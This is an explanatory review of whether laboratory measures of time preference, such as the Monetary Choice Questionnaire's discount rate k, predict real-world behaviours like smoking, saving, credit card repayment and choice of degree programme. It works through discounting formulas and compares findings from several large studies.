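# Whether laboratory-measured discount rates predict real-world behavior

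## What a discount rate is and what it would mean for one to predict behavior

Time preference, or patience, is how much value an outcome keeps for a person when it is delayed. Someone who takes $55 today over $75 in two months gives up $20 to have the money now. Economists call the study of such decisions intertemporal choice, and psychologists call it delay discounting. Both often summarize a person's choices as a discount rate, a number for how fast value falls with delay. A higher rate means less patience.

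Saving for retirement, paying off a credit card, giving up cigarettes and going to the dentist all require a sacrifice now for a benefit later. If patience is a general trait, a discount rate measured with a few minutes of questions about money should help predict all of them. Economists' habit of combining the motives behind such choices into one parameter comes from a model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the model describes.

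### Three formulas

Samuelson's version is exponential discounting, which is compound interest run backwards:

V = A/(1 + ρ)^T

In exponential discounting, V = A/(1 + ρ)^T, where V is the value now of an amount A that arrives in T years, and ρ is the annual discount rate. A person who finds $100 now and $120 in a year equally good has a ρ of 20%. Each year of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so a person who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because time has passed.

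Psychologists mostly prefer the hyperbolic formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

D is the delay in days and k is the discount rate. Value drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so k is the daily rate only at zero delay; by day D the rate has fallen to k/(1 + kD). People who discount this way can reverse their choices. Someone with a k of 0.01 values $75 in 61 days at about $47 now, so she takes $55 today instead. If both payments are pushed back by a year, the $75 is worth $14.26 to her now and the $55 is worth $11.83, so she plans to wait for the $75, but she will drop that plan as the earlier payment approaches. *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking* (Bickel, Odum and Madden, 1999) compared the two formulas on the choices of smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked, and the hyperbola fitted better in 74 of 89 comparisons.

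Behavioral economists tend to use a third formula, called beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic:

V = βδ^T × A for any delay T above zero, and V = A for money available now

The factor δ reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each period of delay. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the value of anything not available immediately, but only once, however long the wait. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, note that when β is exactly 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Suppose a person's β is 0.8 and her δ is 0.99 a month. She would take $90 today over $100 next month, which is worth only $79.20 to her now, but she would prefer $100 in seven months to $90 in six.

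The choice of formula affects what a discount rate should be expected to predict. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, points out that steady impatience implies short-sighted choices in general, but not broken diets and other failures of self-control. Those follow only from a formula in which preferences shift as the date approaches. A researcher who wants to explain relapse among smokers therefore needs questions that can detect present bias by varying whether the earlier payment comes today or later.

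### From 27 choices to one k

The most widely used paper-and-pencil instrument is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, from Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. It consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum after a delay of one week to about six months. Because the smaller sum always comes today, a person with strong present bias can get the same score as a person who discounts steeply at every horizon. Kirby and colleagues gave each participant a 1-in-6 chance of receiving their choice on one randomly drawn item. Many later studies use hypothetical money.

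Each item has its own point of indifference, the k at which both options are worth the same. For $55 today or $75 in 61 days:

55 = 75/(1 + 61k)

1 + 61k = 75/55 ≈ 1.364

k ≈ 0.364/61 ≈ 0.006 per day

Anyone with a k above 0.006 takes the $55, and anyone with a lower k waits. One answer therefore shows whether a person's k is above or below a certain value, and the other questions test other values. PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)* lists the items in nine steps of three, from the lowest k to the highest. The lowest item, with a k of 0.00016, offers $34 today or $35 in 186 days, and only a very patient person would wait. The highest, at 0.25, offers $31 today or $85 in a week.

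A consistent respondent waits for all the generous offers and takes the money today on all the stingy ones, switching once in between. The score is the geometric mean of the two steps on either side of the switch. Someone who waits at every step from 0.016 up and takes the money today at every step from 0.006 down scores the square root of 0.006 × 0.016, or about 0.0098. A respondent who never switches gets the end point, which is 0.25 for always taking the money today and 0.00016 for always waiting. The score is coarse because nine steps allow only ten values when respondents switch at most once, and the questionnaire does not distinguish among the very impatient people who cluster at the top.

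Real answers are less consistent, so researchers usually pick the k that agrees with the most answers. beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to a free software package, works through an example with two respondents. One took the money today on every item up to the 0.016 step and waited on all six items above 0.041. On the three items at 0.041, this respondent waited only for the small reward. Scoring the answers separately by reward size gives a k of about 0.026 for small rewards, 0.064 for medium ones and 0.065 for large ones, with a geometric mean of 0.047. The other respondent waited on 21 of the 27 items and had a k of 0.0006, about 75 times lower.

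Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, used the same 27 items but a statistical model in place of the switching point. In their model the chance that a person waits rises smoothly with the gap between the discounted later sum and the sum available today:

P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(X − Y/(1 + kD)))

X is the sum offered today and Y is the later sum. The estimate is the k that makes the person's 27 answers most probable. In the three samples, mostly recruited around Boston or on the web, the median k was 0.006 or 0.007, so the typical participant was roughly indifferent between the two options in the $55 item.

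At a k of 0.006, $100 a year away is worth 100/(1 + 0.006 × 365), or about $31 now. People vary widely around that value. In the sample that Chabris and colleagues recruited for a study of body weight, $100 in a year would be worth about $89 to a person at the 5th percentile of k and less than $3 to a person at the 95th. With a tail that long, a few extreme scores can distort an ordinary regression. Chabris and colleagues therefore dropped the top 5% of scores, then repeated the analysis on the full sample using percentile ranks and reached the same qualitative results. Other researchers take the logarithm of k.

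### What a small correlation amounts to

Once researchers have a k for each person, they can compute its correlation with field behavior, meaning what people do outside the study. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities vary together across people. Its square, R squared, is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. If the correlation between k and smoking were 0.10, R squared would be 0.01, so k would account for 1% of the variance in smoking.

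One percent sounds like nothing, and it helps to translate it into people. Suppose half of a sample smokes, and a researcher divides the sample into an impatient half and a patient half of equal size. This is what different correlations between half and habit would look like:

| r | Variance explained | Smokers in the impatient half | Smokers in the patient half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 55% | 45% |
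| 0.20 | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 75% | 25% |

(Cutting a continuous score into halves throws information away, so for k itself the translation is only rough.)

If half of people smoke and r is 0.10, knowing whether a stranger belongs to the impatient or the patient half improves a guess about whether he smokes from 50 right in 100 to 55. That is almost no use to a doctor with one patient, but it might matter more to a health ministry, because among a million people the impatient half would contain 50,000 more smokers than the patient half. The relative difference is larger when the behavior is less common. If only one person in ten smokes, the same r corresponds to smoking rates of about 13% in the impatient half and 7% in the patient half, nearly double, though the variance explained is still 1%.

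### Four claims in one verb

"Predicts" can mean that two things correlate at one time. The title of the paper by Chabris and colleagues uses the word in this sense, since participants answered the money questions and reported on their exercise, smoking or credit card bills as part of the same study. This is the weakest claim and the easiest to test, but it is also open to the most explanations.

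To forecast behavior, a researcher must measure patience first and observe the behavior later, ideally behavior that had not begun when patience was measured. Meier and Sprenger cite studies of this kind that link measures of patience to later school achievement, borrowing and loan default. This order rules out the possibility that the later behavior changed the earlier score, but both could still result from something older, such as family income. A forecast also depends on the score staying stable over time, and Meier and Sprenger found a correlation of only about 0.5 between the same people's choices a year apart.

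A lender or an insurer would care less about whether k was measured before the behavior than about whether k improves a prediction that already uses age and, often, much else about the customer. A sizable correlation between k and a behavior can vanish once schooling is accounted for, if impatient people also have less schooling and schooling explains the behavior. A small correlation can still compare well with those of other predictors, and Chabris and colleagues rest much of their case on comparing k with age, sex and education. Showing that k alone explains as much as education alone is different from showing that k adds something when education is already in the equation, so a reader has to check which of the two a study reports.

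A further claim is that impatience causes the behavior. If impatience makes people smoke, then changing their patience would change their smoking. Anyone who hopes to help people by training their patience relies on this causal claim, but comparisons between groups cannot establish it. In the original questionnaire study, 56 people addicted to heroin had discount rates on average twice those of 60 controls of similar age. Steep discounters may be more likely to take up heroin, heroin may make people discount more steeply, or a hard life may lead to both heroin use and steep discounting. Bickel and colleagues faced the same problem with tobacco. Their ex-smokers discounted much like people who had never smoked, and the researchers offered two explanations. Smoking may raise discounting, with the effect wearing off after quitting, or the groups may have differed through selection, for example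 if more patient smokers were the ones who managed to quit.

The size of r does not show whether patience affects the behavior. A strong correlation may reflect a shared cause, and a real effect can produce a tiny r if the people in a sample differ little in patience or if many other things also affect the behavior. Cigarette taxes and a partner's habits, for example, also influence smoking.

### Ranking people and measuring a level

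All four claims concern differences between people, so none of them shows that the measured level is right. Multiplying every k in a sample by ten would leave k's correlation with smoking unchanged, even though the typical participant would then value $100 in a year at about $4 instead of $31. Researchers can rank people nearly as well by counting their patient choices as by fitting a hyperbola to estimate k. In the data behind *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, the share of items on which a participant chose to wait correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k.

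The measured rates are hard to believe if taken literally. By this measure, the typical participant in Boston valued $100 in a year at $31 today, and so should be glad to borrow for a year at about 219% interest. Frederick and colleagues find it equally odd that someone with several thousand dollars in a bank account earning 4% would prefer $100 today to $150 in a year. The 219% figure also depends on the formula used. Under exponential discounting, the same indifference between $55 today and $75 in 61 days gives an annual rate of about 540%. Both figures extrapolate to a year, because the longest delay in the questionnaire is 186 days.

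Published estimates of discount rates vary widely. Frederick and colleagues gathered the annual rates implied by every study they could find, from experiments and from real decisions such as the purchase of household appliances, and the rates ran from −6 percent to infinity. (Meier and Sprenger, citing the review, give the range as 0 percent to thousands of percent.) The study that introduced the Monetary Choice Questionnaire is listed at 50 percent to 55,700 percent. The spread did not narrow over the quarter century that the review covers. Part of it comes from differences in procedure, and part from other things that make later money less attractive, such as doubt about whether it will arrive. Frederick and colleagues count the effect of such doubt as discounting but not as time preference. An economist who wants to put a discount rate into a model of retirement saving needs the level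 of the rate, and so has good reason to distrust these figures. But to test whether impatient answers go with impatient behavior, the questionnaire only has to put people in roughly the right order.

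## Studies that test one discount measure against many behaviors

Most researchers who have checked discount rates against behavior have looked at one behavior at a time, often by comparing people who have an addiction with people who don't. This leaves room for selective reporting, because a researcher who finds no link between impatience and, for example, flossing may never write up the result. Small samples make the problem worse. With 126 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.08 and journals publish only significant results, a study of that size will be published only when chance has made the measured correlation more than twice the true one.

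A better test is to measure patience the same way for everyone in a sample, ask them about many behaviors, and report every result. Chabris and colleagues did this with 555 people and 15 behaviors, and they reported both the behaviors their measure predicted and those it didn't.

### Fifteen behaviors in three samples

The 555 people came from three projects. The first was a study of body weight with 126 people. Chabris and colleagues advertised around Boston for normal-weight, overweight and obese volunteers, and weighed and measured everyone in the laboratory. In the second, 103 people, about two-thirds of them university students, came in for several hours of mostly cognitive tests. In the third, 326 people took part online after answering notices on sites such as Craigslist or emails to groups such as science graduate students. They averaged 18.5 years of education.

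In the body-weight sample, k correlated at 0.28 with body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters). This estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 126 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.43. In the same sample, k correlated at 0.24 with packs of cigarettes a week, 0.23 with lack of exercise and 0.14 with not being on a diet. No correlation in the other two samples exceeded 0.28. In the sample that took the cognitive tests, k correlated at 0.24 with BMI and 0.11 with lack of exercise.

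The online sample was the largest and covered 14 of the 15 behaviors, but its results were much weaker. For eight of the 14, k accounted for 0.1% of the variance or less. When the researchers held age, sex, education and cognitive ability constant, k had a significant effect in the expected direction on only two behaviors, BMI and paying the credit card bill in full. Four of the eight health coefficients had the wrong sign. People with higher discount rates reported more exercise, more dental check-ups, more flossing and better compliance with prescriptions, and the result for prescriptions was statistically significant.

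Chabris and colleagues call the online data noisy and suggest that the lack of a controlled laboratory setting may be partly why. They also combined each person's behaviors into an index, which correlated with k at 0.38 in the body-weight sample but only about 0.09 online.

### One choice from 42,863 people

The BBC collected a much larger sample, using a much cruder measure, through a web survey on sex differences that accompanied a television series. One question asked people to choose between a hypothetical £45 in three days and £70 in three months. Reimers, Maylor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between a one-shot delay discounting measure and age, income, education*, analyzed the answers of 42,863 UK residents aged 21 to 65. A single choice can only sort people into two groups, but in a separate check the researchers gave 69 people both this question and a longer discounting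 task, and the question put 60 of them in the same half as the longer task did.

Reimers and colleagues then analyzed all the characteristics together to see which were associated with taking the £45. Smoking had an odds ratio of 1.49, so if a nonsmoker has a 50% chance of taking the £45, an otherwise identical smoker has about a 60% chance. By the same comparison, the chance is about 56% for someone who had been unfaithful to a partner in the past five years, and about the same for someone whose BMI is ten points higher. Younger people, women, people with less education or income, and people who first had sex at a younger age were also more likely to take the £45.

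Daily coffee, daily alcohol and weekly drug use were not significantly associated with discounting. The result for drugs surprised the researchers, because many earlier studies had found steep discounting among drug users. When they removed smoking from the analysis, the association with drug use became significant, with an odds ratio of 1.23. Many drug users also smoke, so it is hard to separate the two habits' associations with discounting.

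With 42,863 people, a correlation of 0.01 is enough for statistical significance, so the tiny p-values don't mean these links are strong. Classification accuracy is a better measure of their strength. Guessing the more popular option for everybody is correct 51.1% of the time. Using all the demographic characteristics and behaviors together raises that to 58.2%, or about seven more people in every hundred, and some of the gain comes from age, sex, education and income.

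This study also offers less protection against selective reporting than the others. Reimers and colleagues picked the behaviors after the survey, by searching the questionnaire for items that could count as impulsive, though they did report the behaviors that discounting failed to predict. One benefit of this approach was that participants had no reason to connect the money question with the questions about smoking or sex, so they were unlikely to adjust their answers to make them consistent.

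### Guessing what one person does

Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, argue that studies like these do not measure prediction. A researcher who fits a model to a sample and then tests it on the same sample will overestimate how well it predicts, because the model has partly fit random variation in the data. A doctor or a lender would want to know how well the model predicts the behavior of people outside the sample.

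They tested this with cross-validation. They split the sample into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, used it to predict the behavior of everyone in the tenth, and repeated the process until they had predicted every part. The predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than the base rate, which is the share a researcher would get right by predicting the most common behavior for everyone. If 80% of a sample does not smoke, the model has to be right about more than 80% of people to add anything.

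Arfer and Luhmann's first sample was 181 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person took three kinds of money-choice task, one of them based on items from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, and reported on behaviors such as tobacco use, flossing, saving and late credit card payments. The correlations between the tasks and the behaviors were small, similar to those Chabris and colleagues found. In cross-validation, none of the tasks predicted any yes-or-no behavior better than guessing the more common answer for everyone. Among the behaviors measured as amounts, one task predicted exercise very slightly better than guessing the average for everyone. More elaborate machine-learning methods barely improved the predictions.

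The other, much better sample came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which follows a nationally representative group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. In 2006 interviewers asked people to imagine winning $1,000 and say how much extra they would need to wait a month for it, and how much to wait a year. Arfer and Luhmann compared the answers of 7,127 people with 40 behaviors and outcomes. For the 32 yes-or-no items they ran 64 significance tests, one per item for each waiting period, and 47 were significant. Predictions from these answers were still poor. They were right 57% of the time about who had a retirement account, against a base rate of 52%, and 54% of the time about who often checked nutritional information, against 51%. For the other 30 items, the gain was less than one percentage point, and for 16 of those the predictions were worse than the base rate.

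The results of a more flexible model show why they insisted on cross-validation. This model grouped people who had given the same two answers and predicted that each person would behave like the majority of their group. For the people used to build the model, its predictions about retirement accounts were right 61% of the time. For new people, its predictions were worse than the simpler model's for nearly every behavior.

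These results are less damaging than they look, because the share of correct guesses can miss a real difference between groups when a behavior is uncommon. If 13% of impatient people and 7% of patient people smoke, the best guess about anyone in either group is still that they don't, so knowing how patient they are won't improve the score. An insurer could still use the difference between the groups. The two exceptions, retirement accounts and checking nutritional information, had base rates close to 50%, where a small difference in patience is enough to change the best guess. At those base rates, a correlation of only about 0.14 is enough to guess correctly 57% of the time. Arfer and Luhmann see no conflict between their results and the many significant correlations in earlier studies, but they conclude that these tests, used alone, don't help in guessing what a particular person does.

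### Thirty-six behaviors, measured twice

The most thorough study of this kind is Bartels, Li and Bharti's *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?* (2023). They recruited 1,576 Americans through Mechanical Turk and a market research company and surveyed them in December 2013 and again about four and a half months later. The main sample is the 1,308 people who completed both surveys.

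Participants made 12 hypothetical choices, such as $504 now or $524 in a month, and $457 now or $551 in six months. Some choices were between two future payments, such as $816 in six months or $1,028 in a year. Each person's score was the number of times they chose the later payment, and the average was 5.25. Bartels and colleagues wanted a scale that would separate patient people from impatient ones, and did not try to estimate anyone's discount rate, k.

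Participants also reported on 36 behaviors, from retirement saving to leaving dirty dishes overnight. A separate group had judged which direction was more far-sighted for each behavior, and the researchers scored the answers so that a positive correlation always means patient people behave more prudently. They measured 15 other variables, including age, gender, parents' education, personality, impulsiveness, financial literacy and skill with numbers.

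The table shows eleven of the 36 results. The second column is the plain correlation with patience. The third shows how many standard deviations the behavior rises for each additional standard deviation of patience, holding the 15 other variables constant. The last is the correlation a panel of experts expected.

| Behavior | Correlation with patience | With 15 other variables held constant | Experts' average forecast |
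|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the credit card balance in full | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Accumulating wealth | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Getting dental cleanings | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Reaching a high level of education | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Saving a high percentage of income | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Not smoking or chewing tobacco | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Not gaining excess weight | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
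| Not gambling or buying lottery tickets | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Getting routine physical check-ups | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Not drinking alcohol | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Actively exercising | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

Bartels and colleagues compared these correlations with four benchmarks, the first of which was zero. Twenty of the 36 correlations were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two. With the 15 other variables held constant, patience was still associated with more prudent behavior in 18 cases. The association with education nearly disappeared, while the one with paying off the card fell only from 0.31 to 0.25. But most of the correlations were small, and in a sample of 1,308 people even a correlation of 0.06 is significant. The median size was 0.07, or about half of one percent of the variance, and a quarter of the correlations were 0.03 or smaller.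 Correcting for measurement error raises the median only to 0.10.

All 36 correlations are available. If only the twelve with p-values below 0.001 had been reported, the average correlation would have been 0.16, twice the average for the full set.

The two surveys also show whether the results depend on people answering all the questions in one sitting. For paying off the card they did not. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.29 whether patience and payment came from the same survey or from different ones. (The figure of 0.31 is slightly higher because it uses each person's average over both surveys, which removes some noise.)

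Patience correlated more strongly with an index of financial behaviors (0.27) than with an index of health behaviors (0.16) or one of personal matters such as bedtimes and speeding tickets (0.15). When Bartels and colleagues compared the individual correlations, they found that the advantage of financial behaviors came almost entirely from paying off credit cards. Using coupons and taking out a mortgage had correlations close to zero. The researchers had also asked people to rate all 36 behaviors on 23 characteristics, hoping to find out what kind of behavior patience predicts. The ratings produced a few significant patterns, but none that made theoretical sense to them. They write that "we do not know why" patience matters for some behaviors and hardly for others.

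The studies also don't agree very well on which behaviors discount rates predict. According to Bartels and colleagues, *Time preferences and consumer behavior*, by Bradford, Courtemanche and colleagues (2017), reported significant associations with alcohol use, credit card debt, savings and exercise, but not with sunscreen or efficient energy use. Bartels and colleagues themselves found no significant correlation for alcohol or exercise, and a small but significant one of 0.08 for sunscreen. Dental visits had the third-highest correlation among their 36 behaviors, but the correlation had the wrong sign in Chabris and colleagues' online sample. Paying the credit card in full has been the most consistent, with correlations of 0.23 in that online sample and 0.31 in Bartels and colleagues' study. Researchers can't safely assume that patience will predict some other prudent behavior.

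### First in 2008, mid-table in 2023

Chabris and colleagues concede that the discount rate, k, explains little of the variation in any one behavior, but they call it the most important variable they have for explaining differences in behavior that involves trade-offs between the present and the future. Bartels and colleagues also compared patience with other predictors, and it ranked in the middle of the 16.

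Part of the disagreement goes away on a closer look at the earlier results. This is the share of variance that each predictor explained by itself, averaged over the behaviors in each sample:

| Predictor | Body-weight sample (126) | Cognitive-test sample (103) | Online sample (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Age | 2.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Sex | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
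| Education | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Depression symptoms | 4.4% | not used | not used |
| Cognitive ability | not used | 3.1% | 1.9% |

(The figures for age allow for a curved relationship.)

The discount rate was the strongest predictor only in the two laboratory samples, where it clearly outperformed age, sex and education but narrowly outperformed depression symptoms and cognitive ability. In the online sample, which was larger than the other two combined and covered far more behaviors, it outperformed only education. Chabris and colleagues point out that they derived cognitive ability from 441 questions and the discount rate from 27, which made the comparison uneven. That is a fair point about patience as a trait, but someone choosing survey measures has to work with the score as it is.

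In the later study, patience alone explained an average of about 1.2% of the variance across 36 behaviors, much closer to the 0.8% in the online sample than to the 5.3% in the body-weight sample. This makes it harder to dismiss the online result as bad data. The body-weight figure may be high partly because the study covered few people and behaviors. Recruitment may also have raised it, since advertising separately for obese and normal-weight people widens the range of BMI and makes a correlation with BMI easier to find.

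The other reason for the different rankings is the competition. Chabris and colleagues compared k with a few demographic facts plus either depression or cognitive ability. Bartels and colleagues added the five main dimensions of personality, a standard questionnaire on impulsiveness, and scales for financial literacy, planning and the tendency to overspend. They ranked the 16 predictors in two ways, always with all of them in the same equation:

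- By the number of behaviors that a predictor was significantly related to, patience came behind age, parents' education, extraversion and impulsiveness.
- By the typical size of the relationship, it came behind age, extraversion, conscientiousness, impulsiveness, financial literacy and skill with numbers.

That would rank patience fifth by one count and seventh by the other. Bartels and colleagues chose the behaviors because they have delayed consequences, which should have given patience an advantage.

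Differences between the samples also matter. Age did better than patience on both counts in the later study, whose participants ranged in age from 18 to 86. Chabris and colleagues had nobody over 61 in any sample, and half of the people who took the cognitive tests were 22 or younger. Age cannot explain much among people who are nearly all young. Bartels and colleagues did not test education as a predictor in the later study because they treated it as one of the 36 outcomes.

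The impulsiveness questionnaire may have had an unfair advantage. People who like to think of themselves as disciplined can describe both their character and their card payments that way, which would raise the correlation between the two. A choice between $504 now and $524 in a month gives them less opportunity to present themselves as disciplined. Chabris and colleagues make a similar argument for money-choice tasks, in which people reveal their impatience through decisions instead of describing it. This objection doesn't apply to age, which takes one question to measure and predicted more than patience did.

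Bartels and colleagues do not recommend abandoning the measure. It is short, works online and outperformed several well-established scales. It also outperformed many variables that no one would expect to predict the behaviors well, though not always by much. For example, height, which participants reported so that the researchers could calculate BMI, was a worse predictor than patience for 29 of the 36 behaviors and at least as good for the other seven.

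### What 55 experts expected

Readers may differ on whether a correlation of 0.07 is surprisingly low, so Bartels and colleagues asked researchers in the field what they would have expected. They invited 114 researchers, and 55 took part. More than half had studied choices over time for over ten years. Each saw the wording of all 36 questions and forecast the correlation with patience. They received $100, and the best forecaster could choose a charity to receive $500.

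The experts' average forecast was 0.11, slightly higher than the average observed correlation of 0.08. Their average forecast was significantly too high for 16 behaviors and too low for six. Some of the largest errors were for exercise (forecast 0.14, observed −0.01) and education (forecast 0.27, observed 0.16). The forecasts were too high for all ten of the behaviors least related to patience, and the average forecast was too low for paying off the card, which had the strongest correlation in the study.

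As a group, the experts were good at forecasting which behaviors patience would predict better than others, and their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.60 with the results. Most of that accuracy came from pooling their opinions, since the typical expert's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.28, and just one of the 55 experts beat the group average. Experts with more years or more projects in the field did no better than the rest. Their confidence was suitably low, and 51 of them described it as "some" or "a little."

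The individual forecasts were poor in absolute terms. The average expert missed by 0.14 per behavior, which is larger than most of the correlations being forecast. Predicting zero for all 36 behaviors would have produced an average error of about 0.08. These errors matter beyond the contest because researchers rely partly on such hunches to decide which behaviors to study. If they expect patience to predict exercise and one small study finds that it does, they have little reason to look further.

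### Self-reports and volunteers

Nearly all the behavior in these studies is self-reported. The main exception is height and weight in Chabris and colleagues' laboratory study of body weight. People forget how often they floss, and some don't want to admit it. Such errors weaken the correlations if they are random, but strengthen them if some people exaggerate both their patience and their prudence. Self-report could therefore bias the results in either direction. Arfer and Luhmann point out that they asked about objective facts, such as minutes of sleep, which leave less room for interpretation than feelings do. People can still be wrong about how long they sleep.

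The choice of behaviors is also open to question, because some of the weak results in the study by Bartels and colleagues concern behavior that a patient person has no obvious reason to prefer. They count paying enough tax during the year to get a refund as far-sighted, though an economist might call this an interest-free loan to the government. Drinking no coffee, using coupons, taking out a mortgage and marrying late are doubtful tests of patience too. But removing all five would raise the median correlation only to about 0.08. Exercise, overeating, alcohol and reckless driving are standard examples of trade-offs between the present and the future, and their correlations were all within 0.03 of zero.

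Most participants were volunteers who happened to see an advertisement or use a website. Chabris and colleagues had many students and graduates, and they warn that people in such samples probably vary less than the population in both patience and behavior, which usually lowers correlations. Bartels and colleagues lost 17% of their participants between the two surveys. Skill with numbers and parents' education both helped predict who dropped out, so the results for those two variables are less certain. The main analysis gave consistent results when they repeated it using only the first survey.

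The National Longitudinal Survey is the best check on whether relying on volunteers is the problem. Its participants represent a generation of Americans, from every level of education and income, and were interviewed in person. Their measured patience still did not help predict most of their behavior. The survey's weakness is that it measured patience with two hypothetical questions about $1,000. A study that gave a nationally representative sample a longer money-choice task, and took their behavior from bank and medical records, would be a stronger test than any of these studies.

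## Saving, borrowing, credit and earnings

In the surveys, money choices predicted paying the credit card bill in full more consistently than any other behavior, but the researchers relied on people's own reports of whether they paid. In Meier and Sprenger's *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010), participants chose between sooner and later payments of real money, and the researchers matched these choices to tax returns and to credit bureau records of what participants owed. *Impatience and Credit Behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that the participants came from low-to-moderate income households. A 2008 draft, *Charging Myopically Ahead*, calls them subprime borrowers.

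Meier and Sprenger found that participants with present bias were more likely to have credit card debt and owed significantly more. Both results held after controls for disposable income, demographic characteristics and credit constraints.

This finding concerns present bias, not steady impatience, so it is narrower than the claim that impatient people borrow more. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire cannot separate the two, so a researcher who finds that its discount rate, k, correlates with card debt can't tell which one explains the correlation.

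There are good reasons to suspect that present bias contributes to credit card debt. Kuchler and Pagel's *Sticking to Your Plan* notes that the average household with such debt rolls over almost $13,000 each month, typically at annual interest rates well above 10%. Even at 10%, that costs about $1,300 a year. Economists have trouble explaining such expensive borrowing with standard models, in which people discount the future at a constant rate. Present bias makes it easier to understand, because someone can put today's dinner on the card, sincerely plan to clear the balance next month, and make the same plan again when next month comes.

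Credit reports avoid the errors that forgetfulness and embarrassment cause in self-reported debt, but they don't show whether present bias led to the debt. Being short of cash may lead someone both to carry a card balance and to take the immediate payment on the day of the experiment. Controlling for income and credit constraints reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

### Danish teenagers choosing a degree

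A forecast is more convincing if researchers measure patience before people make the decision. *Economic preferences predict higher-education choices* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) measured the patience of Danes aged 18 and 19 who were about to choose what to study. Some of the same researchers had already used a similar task to measure patience in *Time discounting and wealth inequality* (2020), which matched Danes' choices in the task to wealth records and found that more patient people had more wealth.

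In 2018 the researchers invited 13,799 randomly selected young people to an online experiment, and 39% logged on. Participants made 16 decisions about how to divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date. In one decision, they could take 250 kroner (about $40) in eight weeks, or leave some of it for another eight weeks and earn 2.4% on that part. The rate of return varied, and in half of the decisions the earlier payment came within a day. At the end, the computer picked one of each participant's choices at random, including a set of choices about risk, and paid it out through a phone app. Epper and colleagues ranked participants from 1 to 100 by the average share they saved.

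They then looked up what each person applied for. Denmark has a central admissions system in which applicants list programs in order of preference, and the researchers used the first choice in the first year that a person applied. Tuition is free and all students can get a generous government stipend, so lack of money affects these choices less than in most countries. The final sample was 3,132 people in 76 programs. (Four of the 76 are upper secondary tracks, which count as zero years of further study.)

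Theory predicts that patient people will choose longer educational programs and programs whose graduates' earnings start low and rise quickly. To measure how quickly earnings rise, Epper and colleagues used the records of about 330,000 people born between 1975 and 1980. Between age 20 and the mid-forties, average earnings grow by 11.5% a year among people with an economics degree, which takes five years, and by 6.3% among physiotherapists, who study for three. These are the earnings of an older generation, so the study does not show that patient participants went on to earn more themselves. Program length and earnings growth correlate at 0.90, so they hardly count as separate tests of the theory.

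Both predictions held. Programs whose applicants ranked ten percentiles higher in patience were almost a year and a half longer on average, and their graduates' earnings grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster. In Aarhus University's press release, *It Pays to Wait*, one of the researchers describes the first result as a link between a rise of ten places in the patience ranking and nearly 18 more months of study.

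### From a year and a half to 20 days

A teenager ten places further up the patience ranking studies for about 20 days longer. A reader of the press release would think the difference was a year and a half, but that figure compares the average applicants of different programs, and averages vary much less than individuals do.

Everyone who applies to medicine gets the same value for program length, six years, however patient he or she is. This leads to a simple relationship between the two slopes:

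slope across people = slope across programs × (variance of the program averages ÷ variance of individual scores)

Epper and colleagues report slopes of 0.14 years per percentile across programs and 0.0055 years per percentile across people. The ratio of the second slope to the first is about 0.04, so only about 4% of the variation in patience is between programs, and the rest is among people who applied to the same program. The standard deviation is about 29 points for individual ranks and about 6 for program averages, so a gap of ten percentiles is small between two people but very large between two programs.

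The table compares the two ways of analyzing the data. The third and fourth rows hold school grades, risk aversion and family background constant.

| Difference for ten more percentiles of patience | Across programs | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Length of program | 1.4 years | 20 days |
| Annual earnings growth | 2.4 points | 0.09 points |
| Length of program, other variables constant | 0.19 years (10 weeks) | 6 days |
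| Annual earnings growth, other variables constant | 0.23 points | 0.04 points |

Across people, patience correlates at 0.08 with program length and at 0.09 with earnings growth. If half of the applicants chose long programs, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of the more patient half chose them, compared with 46% of the less patient half. The six-day result in the third row is not statistically significant, but the earnings result in the fourth row is.

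Epper and colleagues defend the comparison across programs by arguing that the outcomes differ only between programs. That is reasonable for studying how students drawn to economics differ from those drawn to physiotherapy. But the comparison across people is the relevant one for forecasting what a particular teenager will do.

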